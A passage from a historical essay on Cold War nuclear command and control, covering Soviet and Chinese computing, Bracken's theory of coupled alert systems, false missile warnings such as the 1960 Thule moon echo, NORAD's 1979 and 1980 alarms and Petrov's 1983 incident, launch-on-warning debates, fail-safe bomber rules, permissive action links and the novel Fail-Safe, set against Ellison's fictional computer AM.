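Soviet priorities also differed. In *Вычислительная техника и программирование в ЦНИИ 45 Министерства обороны (1960-1990)*, a Russian history of computing at a Defence Ministry institute, Barskiy and Revich write that missile designers and atomic scientists were the main users of the first Soviet computers. From the second half of the 1950s, the builders of missile defence, missile warning and space tracking became the main customers for the fastest machines. Earnest was right if he meant that the Soviets had no chain of giant centres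 like those of SAGE, but wrong if he meant that Soviet officers defended their airspace without computing equipment.

### Kitov, Glushkov and a network for the whole country

In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a Soviet colonel who ran a Defence Ministry computing centre, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to propose a nationwide computer network. The armed forces would build a chain of computing centres, and civilian planners would use the centres' spare capacity to manage the economy. The Defence Ministry rejected the idea, and Kitov lost his post and his membership of the Communist Party.

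The mathematician Viktor Glushkov took up the civilian half of the plan in Kyiv in the early 1960s. His system, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, was to have a main centre in Moscow and up to 200 regional and 20,000 local centres, through which factories would report what they made and needed. A detailed version reached the top of the Soviet government in 1970, according to the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), but the leadership never paid for the full network.

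The historian Vyacheslav Gerovitch told Serious Science that these plans belonged to a wider movement of Soviet scientists who hoped that *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, would free their fields from the rigid doctrines of the Stalin years. OGAS would have resembled AM in size, but its purpose was to count goods such as steel and shoes. In 1967 it was still only a plan.

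The Soviet Union paid for computer networks when the armed forces wanted them, so money was not the only obstacle. The historian Benjamin Peters told the BBC that military networks were working throughout this period, but that a civilian network that could influence the economy was a different matter. Kitov had asked the army to share its machines with civilians, and it refused.

### China

China's first computers were Soviet designs. In 1958 engineers in Beijing finished the Model 103, based on a small Soviet machine called the M-3, and in 1959 they finished the larger Model 104, based on one of Lebedev's machines. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960 as the two governments fell out. In 1964 Chinese engineers completed a large machine of their own design, the Model 119. It could do about 50,000 operations per second, and scientists used it for calculations, including some for nuclear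 weapons work.

China tested its first atomic bomb, with a yield of about 22 kilotons, on 16 October 1964. Two years later it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own territory. On 17 June 1967, three months after Ellison's story appeared, it tested a hydrogen bomb of about 3.3 megatons, 150 times as powerful as the first bomb. The 1964 test may explain why Ellison, writing in 1966, included a Chinese computer when a Cold War story would normally have needed only an American and a Soviet one.

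Of the three machines that supposedly merged into AM, the Chinese one has the least basis in fact. China had no automatic system for warning or command. It had no radar that could warn of a missile attack, and would not build a large one until the 1970s. Its nuclear missile could reach Japan but not Washington or Moscow, and crews needed hours to prepare it for launch. The organisation in charge of its missiles was less than a year old.

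### What a merger would have required

To link up as AM does, computers in different countries would have needed a channel to carry data between them and a shared code so that each could use what the others sent. The combined machine would also have needed control of weapons that it could use without human approval.

The American and Soviet governments had one direct channel, the Washington–Moscow hotline, which they agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and opened at the end of August. It was a pair of teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by wire, though films usually show a red telephone. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. An operator handled every word, and no computer was attached at either end.

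The hotline was also slow. It carried about 66 words a minute, or about 33 bits of text per second, while SAGE's digital lines carried 1,300. Sending the contents of one SAGE computer's memory, about two million bits, over the hotline would have taken more than 17 hours.

Even within the United States, the lack of a shared code was a problem. SAGE's computer used 32-bit words, the IBM 7090 used 36-bit words, and the IBM 1401 had no fixed word length, so a program for one had to be rewritten to run on another. The Soviet and Chinese computers were probably the most compatible between countries, since China's Model 104 followed a Soviet design and could in principle have run programs written for that design. By 1967, though, relations between the two governments were very poor.

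Authority to use the weapons would have been the hardest to obtain. In all three countries, people fired the long-range missiles and flew the bombers. Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending launch orders after a strike has destroyed the leadership, did not enter service until the 1980s. A computer that somehow linked itself to the other countries' computers in 1967 could have sent officers false information, but it would have had to deceive thousands of people into using the weapons.

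In Ellison's 1995 version, the three machines grow until they meet, so they can connect without anyone laying a cable. No computer of the 1960s could enlarge itself, and Strategic Air Command could not get funding for even one deep shaft.

### Two systems that react to each other

Rival command systems can affect each other without a cable connecting them, because each side watches what the other does. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argued this in his 1988 essay *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, writing that American and Soviet nuclear forces had in some respects "combined into a single gigantic nuclear system".

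Bracken began with how each country had joined its warning sensors to its weapons. An army can lose one regiment and fight on, so its parts do not all have to respond to every threat. A nuclear force has to react to even small threats at once, since a single submarine might destroy many of its bombers or kill the national leadership. It does so under central control, using responses planners prepared in advance. The other side's sensors detect the reaction, and its commanders take precautions of their own, which the first side then detects. *Coupling* is the condition in which two systems react to each other so fast that neither side can stop and check.

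Bracken's main example is from April 1978, when two Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles moved unusually close to the American east coast, close enough to strike bomber bases and Washington with very little warning. The US Navy tracked them with underwater microphones. Strategic Air Command raised the alert at several bomber bases and then moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show that it knew where the submarines were. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this, and the submarines soon returned to their usual positions. Bracken argued that in a crisis, Soviet officers might have taken the movement of the bombers as preparation for an attack.

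But the exchange ended quietly. Whether an alert dies away or escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other's last move. Suppose each reply is *k* times as large as the move that provoked it. If *k* is one half, the fifth reply is about 3 per cent of the opening move, and the alert dies away. If *k* is 1.5, the fifth reply is more than seven times the opening move. Real alerts do not follow this rule exactly, but in these terms Bracken's argument is that going on alert raises *k*, because commanders remove the checks that would normally slow their response, while reports arrive faster than anyone can examine them.

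Bracken's example of a runaway alert was the mobilisation of the European armies in 1914. Nothing malfunctioned, but each power's mobilisation gave its rivals reason to begin or speed up their own, and the plans had no provision for reversing it. Bracken compared the alerts to ratchets, which turn in only one direction.

Bracken also described a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when four reports reached American commanders at about the same time: unknown jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. According to Bracken, one of President Eisenhower's aides reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which then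 meant all-out nuclear strikes. The case shows how separate events can look like one attack. It is weaker evidence of coupling, since Bracken describes no Soviet reaction to the American alarm.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which led to the largest American alert of the Cold War, counts against the strongest form of the argument. Within a day of the order to prepare for war, Strategic Air Command had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready, according to Wainstein and colleagues, and it kept about 65 nuclear-armed bombers in the air. The Soviet government announced that it was raising the readiness of its forces, but it does not seem to have prepared its long-range weapons on a similar scale. Bracken might reply that the two systems were less tightly coupled in 1962, since he dated most of the change to the following twenty-five years. That is fair, but it leaves his theory without a nuclear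 example of the spiral he feared.

Coupling was therefore weak when Ellison wrote the story. The United States had missile-warning radars, but the Soviet Union's first ones were not yet in regular service. Soviet spy satellites sent their film back to Earth in capsules, so a photograph of bombers on alert might have arrived days late. China could barely observe the other two forces.

A coupled system also differs from AM in having no purpose of its own. In Bracken's account, two governments that both want to avoid war could still end up in one, with people making every decision, because each precaution looks like a threat to the other side. AM wants to kill and knows what it is doing. The closest thing to coupling in Ellison's work is in the 1995 version, before AM wakes, when the makers program each machine to keep up with its rivals, so that each grows because the others do, without anyone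 having to intend the result.

China is now part of the problem Bracken described. His later essay, *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World* (2019), counted nine countries with nuclear weapons and at least eighteen that took part in nuclear command or closely related work, some by hosting American bombs and others by supplying warning or intelligence. A move by one country can now set off reactions in several others, and a state might not know whose move it is reacting to, since cyberattacks are hard to trace. Bracken wrote that nobody yet knew how such a system would behave.

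## False warnings and launching on warning

A warning system can start an alert even when the enemy has done nothing, unlike in Bracken's main example, where each side reacted to something the other had done. A *false warning* is a report that an attack is under way when none is. Sometimes a sensor detects something harmless and the equipment treats it as a missile. At other times a computer or communications link produces the report by itself, much as dead telephone lines could produce "fire" commands for Bomarc.

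The danger of a false warning depends on how a government plans to respond to warnings. *Launch on warning* means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Suppose an enemy fires missiles at noon that will land at 12.30. A government that fires at 11.45, because its spies think an attack is coming, has made a first strike. If it fires at 12.15, it has launched on warning. If it fires at 12.40, it has retaliated after impact with whatever survived, which planners call *riding out* the attack. But if the warning was false and the enemy fired nothing, the 12.15 launch is a first strike, even though the people who ordered it believe they are retaliating, and they cannot recall the missiles as they could bombers.

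American officials often wrote "launch under attack" instead of "launch on warning". The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave both terms the same meaning, according to a collection of declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington. Some writers, however, use "launch under attack" only for cases in which commanders wait for stronger confirmation.

### The moon over Greenland

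On 5 October 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave, the computer scientist Alan Borning explained in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

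The mistake probably arose because radar measures distance by timing echoes. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and if the equipment matches the echo with a more recent pulse, it places the moon only a few thousand kilometres away.

NORAD's officers had good reason to doubt the alarm because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. It is less clear how long they took to dismiss it. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says they quickly understood that it was false. A Danish chronology, Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, gives twenty minutes, but this figure is weak evidence because the chronology misidentifies the radar as White Alice, a communications network in Alaska.

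Ellison's first readers could have known about this alarm from an April 1961 *Reader's Digest* article, but the false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for many years. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02 a.m. The operators had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). NORAD learned that nothing had exploded at the predicted time.

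### NORAD's screens in 1979 and 1980

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says the pattern unmistakably showed a strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw it too. The pattern was realistic because it came from a simulation. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but according to the National Security Archive, the simulation was part of a test of NORAD's computers and somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact fault.

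Officers checked NORAD's display against satellite and radar data, some of which reached Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon directly, without NORAD's processing. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown reported the result to President Carter, and his report survives with William Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). (This Odom was a White House military aide, not the author of the game guide.) NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while radars that were working normally detected none. Brown wrote that officers noticed such discrepancies within a minute and judged the alarm false in under six.

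Papers that the National Security Archive published in 2020 are less reassuring. They report 1,400 missiles on the screens and indicate that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's timing. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

Ten fighters took off during the alarm, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews did and that bombers prepared to take off.

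One well-known story about that day is doubtful. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. But the November alarm happened in daytime. Brzezinski may have confused it with the alarm that began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980.

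That night, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory, and the Pentagon's screens showed a different attack. Borning says that about 100 B-52 crews received the order and that officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

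Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the officers disbelieved the displays because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a machine that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same form as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. The system lacked the standard checks for such errors, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending out. On 6 June, engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. This reproduced the false warning, and bomber crews started their engines again.

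NORAD then added the missing checks and display, and changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled an attack. It also opened a separate $16 million test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. These measures addressed the known faults, but in 1985 the GAO told Congress that false reports had continued.

### Petrov's five missiles

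On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the warning centre. Relations with the United States were very bad, and earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people. Checks showed that the satellite was working properly.

Petrov had only minutes to respond, and he told his commanders that the alarm was false before he knew it was. He acted partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had set off the satellite's false alarm.

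The Union of Concerned Scientists says in one passage that the procedures required Petrov to report an attack, and in another that following them would have meant recommending a launch. The first account is safer to rely on, because Petrov's job was to warn of attacks and he did not control any missiles. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide what to do, but with less time and with a report from their own warning centre that the attack was real.

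The Soviet Union kept the incident secret. Four years later, Borning wrote that he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had ever failed in this way.

### How many alarms there were

When American sensors detected something unusual, duty officers at the four main command posts held a *missile display conference*. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, more senior officers joined a *threat assessment conference*. The third level, a *missile attack conference*, would have brought in the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

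Hart and Goldwater published the numbers for eighteen months:

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on a possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

In the first half of 1980, officers held almost twelve routine conferences a day. Many followed the detection of something real that was plainly no threat, or a change in the position of the sensors, so not all were false alarms. The 147 conferences on possible threats, about one every four days, were closer to false alarms, and none involved an attack. NORAD's spokesmen thought that faulty equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

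The senators listed four threat assessment conferences, called over the alarms of November 1979 and 3 June 1980, an old rocket falling out of orbit, and a Soviet training launch that briefly seemed aimed at the United States. The GAO added a fifth, for 6 June, but this was probably a mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, says that officers dealt with the alarm at a lower level than a threat assessment conference.

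### Why a reliable detector gives mostly false alarms

These figures do not show that the sensors were poor. When an event is very rare, even an excellent detector will give more false alarms than true ones. An invented example shows why. Assume that:

- a warning system gives one verdict a day, "attack" or "no attack";
- on a day with an attack, it gives the alarm 99.9 per cent of the time;
- on a day without one, it gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time;
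- an attack comes on average once in 100 years, and is equally likely on any day;
- an error on one day does not affect the next.

A century has about 36,500 days. The system will give about 36.5 false alarms in that time and almost certainly detect the one attack. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore 1 in 37.5, or 2.7 per cent. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance of detecting it and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a quiet day, then

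P(attack, given an alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Better software, AI included, can improve *d* and *f*, but it cannot change how rarely attacks happen.

In 1969 Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on President Nixon's staff, wrote that a planned warning satellite might give one false alarm a year. If an attack came once a century, there would be 100 false alarms for every real one. Lynn also reported that half of the first reports from an over-the-horizon radar were false.

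Confirmation by a second sensor greatly raises the chance that an alarm is real, to about 96 per cent if the second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are unrelated. American procedures therefore called for both satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine, and radars, which detect the missile itself. But the figure does not hold if both signals pass through one faulty computer, or if both sensors are of the same kind and the same sunlight can mislead them.

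The result also depends heavily on *p*. If officers in a crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100, a single alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real. The detector still gives a false alarm on one quiet day in a thousand, and if a false alarm comes during the crisis, the officers have good reason to believe it. Khrushchev's visit to New York made an attack less likely, so an alarm during the visit was less credible.

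### The case for launching on warning

The main reason for launching on warning was that missiles in silos cannot move. As Soviet missiles became more accurate, American planners feared that a first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman force, the main American land-based missiles, in their silos. If the president launched the missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos.

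There seemed to be enough time to launch on warning, at least against missiles from Soviet territory. Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning, and a 1975 study by the research organisation RAND estimated that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. This left perhaps twenty minutes to assess the attack and decide. Missiles from nearby submarines would have allowed far less time.

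Supporters hoped that the ability to launch on warning would deter an attack, so that it would never have to be used. Harold Brown, then a member of the American arms-control delegation, argued in 1970 that it would make an attack on the silos risky and unattractive to the Soviet Union. To be deterred, Soviet leaders only had to think a launch on warning was possible. The RAND analysts wanted the United States to have the capability for this reason, but advised against announcing it as a policy or relying on it.

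The fear of losing the missiles was a weaker argument for launching on warning in the United States than in the Soviet Union. Paul Warnke, a former arms-control negotiator, pointed out that the silos held less than a third of American strategic nuclear forces. The rest were on bombers and submarines, and submarines at sea are hard to find. The Soviet Union kept more of its weapons on land. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) reported that Russia typically had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and that its generals seemed to fear that only tens of their missiles would survive an American attack.

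### Objections from insiders

Some of the strongest objections to launching on warning came from within the defense establishment. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough survived. Paul Nitze, usually a hawk, called the policy "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, though he thought the United States might be forced into it.

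In the autumn of 1979, a few weeks before the November alarm, William Odom found a launch-under-attack option in the war plan and objected to it. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the missile fields were under attack. He also thought the option militarily foolish because many of the missiles were aimed at silos that the Soviet Union would already have emptied, and the explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a later strike.

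Bruce Blair, the most persistent critic, had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times. He later told Congress that the country was "operationally geared for launch on warning", whatever its official doctrine, because commanders doubted that they could absorb an attack and still respond. He considered the warning system fairly fault-tolerant, but not enough to justify relying on it so heavily.

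Blair, writing with Feiveson and von Hippel, also described how little time the policy allowed in practice. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off Norway. It resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin activated the case from which he could order a nuclear launch. After about eight minutes, only a few minutes before their deadline for responding, officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel proposed making missiles slower to fire, for example by pinning open the switches that ignite the engines, so that crews would have to enter each silo before a launch.

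### Whether machines would have made the decision

Critics in these years often claimed that launch on warning would put computers in charge. In *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in the magazine *Science for the People*, Schaefer (1981) wrote that it would leave the decision to attack "entirely to machines". She also quoted William Perry, a former Pentagon research chief, as saying that it "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III".

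The declassified record does not support the literal claim. The Joint Chiefs defined launch under attack as an order by the national leadership after a warning. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, said in 1975 that safeguards could prevent anyone from launching missiles without the president's authority. Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy treated launch on warning as a planned option rather than a policy. Reagan's directive said the United States would not rely on it irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners uncertain. Even Schaefer acknowledged that the version most often discussed gave the president a yes-or-no choice.

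The physicist Richard Garwin came closest to proposing an automatic system. He suggested that if American submarines became vulnerable, about 50 Minuteman missiles should launch when satellites detected a massive attack. They would fly unarmed until they received a coded command. Planners would decide the response in advance, and leaders would only have to confirm that the attack was happening. Garwin calculated that random noise would almost never produce a valid launch code. This addressed the danger that Earnest found in Bomarc, but a false warning could still persuade leaders to send the correct code. Borning also objected that the plan relied on satellites alone, without radar, and that the Soviet Union might respond to the 50 missiles before anyone could show that they were unarmed.

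Hart and Goldwater concluded from the 1980 alarms that Americans depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them". People did stop both alarms. But before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, which left him little room for judgment. The command told him only afterwards to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first, under most conditions. On 3 June, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the crew was still carrying out steps triggered by the conference. These precautions were far from an order to attack, but they show that people following a checklist can act almost as automatically as a machine.

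The critics' better argument was about time. A 1978 Defense Department study accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but said that no policy should force him to. Another official study, in 1981, found that if an attack began with missiles from submarines, leaders might have three and a half minutes before the first strikes on their command and communications network. It found that no existing combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. The Reagan administration responded by trying to improve the communications, and left the decision with the president.

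## Fail-safe rules against an order nobody gave

A false warning could put bombers in the air, but their crews would attack only if they believed they had been ordered to. The armed forces also had to prevent a faulty machine or a rogue officer from producing a false order. Their main protection was a rule that crews must turn back if they heard nothing.

In a *fail-safe* system, such as the repaired Bomarc link, a fault or loss of contact results in no attack. Train brakes work the same way, since air pressure holds them off and a burst hose therefore stops the train. In a *fail-deadly* system, a loss of contact or command leads to retaliation. Bomber crews follow a fail-safe rule if they turn home unless ordered to attack, and a fail-deadly rule if they attack unless ordered to turn home.

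The difference matters because some messages never arrive. Suppose 100 bombers take off on a false alarm, and any message from headquarters fails to reach five of them. Under the fail-safe rule, all 100 come home because they need no message to do so, while under the fail-deadly rule five attack. The fail-safe rule has a drawback in a real war: five bombers turn back when they should go on, and an enemy who destroyed the transmitters could send the whole force home. This is why some planners found fail-deadly arrangements attractive.

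### Positive control

Under Strategic Air Command's fail-safe rule, *positive control*, bombers turned back unless they received a valid order to attack. General Thomas White, the U.S. Air Force's chief of staff, explained the reasons to the Joint Chiefs in the 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. White feared that warning would come late and that leaders would decide slowly, which might leave the bombers on the ground when the attack arrived. He also expected the new missile-warning radars to report false targets, and bombers, unlike missiles, could turn back. In tests, the "go" word had reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. White said he had already instructed Strategic Air Command to launch its alert bombers automatically in an emergency, "without the slightest risk" if the alarm was false.

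*The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, published in Time the same year, described the procedure to the public. When radar picked up something nobody could identify, the commander or a deputy chose one of scores of emergency plans and sent it to some or all of about 70 bases. Crews took off and headed for their targets by way of a *fail-safe point*, which varied with the mission. Headquarters would probably recall them long before they got there. Crews who reached the point without a coded order to continue had to turn round. Those who received one had to check it with their base, make sure an enemy had not sent it, and get a further order confirming it. Normally only the president could give the final order to attack, and headquarters could cancel it until the bombs fell.

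Crews also had to *authenticate* an order by checking it against a secret that only a genuine sender would know. Time's *SAC'S DEADLY DAILY DOZEN*, from about 1961, says the pilot and two other crewmen all had to do this. Regulations also required a second person to watch anyone arming a bomb.

When White claimed that there was no risk, he considered only what American crews might do by mistake. Soviet officers could not know that approaching bombers would turn round, and the Soviet government complained about the flights in 1958. American officials replied that no bomber had ever reached its fail-safe point after an emergency take-off caused by unidentified radar echoes. Even so, launching bombers on every serious alarm was the kind of precaution that Bracken later feared would provoke the other side.

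The same rule governed bombers that were already in the air. Burr (2010) describes a test in late 1958 that kept B-52s flying continuously from a base in Maine. Headquarters regularly sent the crews messages that needed no answer, and only a different message would have committed them to combat. Continuous flying later became routine and led to accidents. B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive debris.

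### Locks on the weapons

Positive control worked only if crews followed the rules. In the 1960s engineers added the *permissive action link*, a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code.

At first, the main worry was American weapons at allied bases in Europe. Members of Congress toured these bases in December 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By one account, they saw allied aircraft on the runway, loaded with nuclear weapons and with foreign pilots in the cockpits, and only a young American sentry with a carbine to keep the weapons under American control.

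Agnew already knew of a device that might help. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, traces it to Don Wilkes, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical parts. Sandia was already fitting missile warheads with safety switches that closed only when they sensed the conditions of flight. These switches would not work in a demolition charge, which never flies. Wilkes had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses, and Agnew realised that keeping the series secret could also stop people from using the weapon without permission. The device was originally called a "prescribed action link", but the armed services, which were arguing with civilian officials over control of the weapons, insisted on "permissive".

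Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO countries until there were plans to lock them, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, at a cost of about 23 million dollars. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims in a memo attached to the order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). In order of difficulty, the locks might:

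- stop one mentally ill person from using a weapon;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the existing locks would probably stop a lone individual and would deter the troops, but would not stop people who had captured a weapon and could work on it. The early codes had four digits, so someone trying one every ten seconds could get through all 10,000 combinations in about 28 hours. Engineers later built locks that disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

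The locks were fail-safe and had the same drawback as positive control: if the code did not arrive, the weapon would not work. Wiesner's solution was to let commanders, if necessary, release the code early to the American officer guarding the weapon. That would make the weapon ready to use but remove most of the protection.

Long-range weapons in the United States got effective locks much later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on Minuteman missiles until officials had considered a feasibility study. According to Blair (2015), the former launch officer, Minuteman control panels required an eight-digit code, but until 1977 it was 00000000 and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that such a code had never been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair has the better evidence, because he quotes a 1973 manual that tells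 crews to keep the switches at eight zeros under normal conditions, and he reports that the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else.

Blair also quotes a 1962 Minuteman checklist for an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch had been satisfied. One more error or malfunction could then start a countdown without an order. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the only measure left was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile.

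### The false order in *Fail-Safe*

In *Fail-Safe*, the American political scientists Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler imagined positive control going wrong because of one faulty part. The *Saturday Evening Post* serialised the novel in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The novel is set in 1967, the year *IF* would later publish Ellison's story.

In the novel, an unidentified aircraft approaches North America and disappears from radar. American bombers fly to their fail-safe points. The aircraft turns out to be an airliner off course, and headquarters recalls the bombers. But a condenser, now usually called a capacitor, has blown in a machine at Strategic Air Command's headquarters, and nobody has noticed. The fault sends an attack signal to a box in the cockpit of Colonel Grady, who leads a group of six bombers. The code on the box matches the one in the crew's secret packets.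 Grady tries to check the order by radio, but Soviet jamming prevents him from hearing headquarters. He takes the jamming as further evidence of war and heads for Moscow.

The president sends fighters after the bombers, but the fighters run out of fuel and crash into the sea. He then telephones Khrushchev, and American officers help the Soviet air defences shoot down the American bombers. Grady's aircraft gets through. When radio contact returns, the president tells him that there is no war, but Grady has been trained to treat a late voice recall as a Soviet trick and ignores him. In Sidney Lumet's film of the novel (1964), Grady also ignores his wife's pleas. To convince the Soviet leaders that the attack was an accident, the president has an American general drop four bombs on New York, where the president's wife is staying.

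No machine decides to attack in *Fail-Safe*. Grady, the pilot, believes that the president has ordered it, so having a person in the cockpit does not prevent the attack. The safeguards also make the error harder to correct. Grady accepts the false order because the code matches, and he disregards the real president's spoken recall because of a rule meant to guard against an enemy imitating the president.

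The British novelist Peter George had already told a similar story in *Red Alert* (1958), published under the pen name Peter Bryant. In his version no equipment fails. General Quinten, who is dying and deluded, orders his bombers to attack the Soviet Union because he believes this will make the world better. A rule about silence is useless here because the crews do receive an order. A lock might have stopped Quinten if he did not have the code. Stanley Kubrick based *Dr. Strangelove* on this novel, and he and George sued over the novel's likeness to *Fail-Safe* and settled out of court.

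### What the real procedure would have prevented

*Time* attacked the accuracy of *Fail-Safe* when the novel was already a bestseller. According to the magazine, Strategic Air Command had no such machine at its headquarters and no such box in its cockpits. Bombers flew to separate points, and each pilot needed a spoken order to continue. If communications failed, the bombers returned home. The magazine concluded that Burdick and Wheeler had written "a complete reversal of the actual fail-safe principle".

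This is only partly fair. Grady attacks because he receives a false order that passes his checks, not because he hears nothing, and the rule about silence doesn't protect against false orders. But the real procedure would probably have stopped him at the next step. If *Time*'s 1958 account is right, he would have needed a second order to confirm the first, and the jamming would have blocked it, so he would have turned back.

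The Bomarc faults had shown that a machine sending a false command was a realistic possibility. A Bomarc needed further commands after "fire", which protected it in much the same way as a confirming order.

The Air Force made its own answer, the film *SAC Command Post*, in 1963 and 1964. As Burr describes it, the film shows the underground headquarters in Nebraska and the gold telephone that would relay the president's orders. The narrator explains that bombers turn back without a "go" message, and that crew members can drop bombs or launch missiles only by acting together. Burr found no evidence that the Air Force ever showed the film. He suggests that its emphasis on readiness for nuclear war may have clashed with President Johnson's efforts to calm relations with Moscow.

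The film leaves out some awkward facts. Don Clawson, a former B-52 pilot whom Burr quotes, wrote that no electronic lock prevented his crew from arming and dropping their weapons. Looking back, he was amazed at the "total reliance" on the crews' integrity. The film also omits *predelegation*, the authority President Eisenhower had given commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. The government kept this secret, so the public in 1964 could not judge how closely the president controlled the weapons.

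### Whether an accident was certain

Burdick and Wheeler did not just warn that such an accident might happen. They wrote in their preface that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur", and Burdick told an interviewer that it was inevitable under present circumstances. Their argument has three premises:

1. The defence system combines many people and machines. Such a system can fail, and the more complex it is, the likelier a failure becomes.
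2. Anything that has some chance of happening will happen, given enough time.
3. When this system fails, the result is an accidental war.

It follows that accidental war is certain if the system stays in place.

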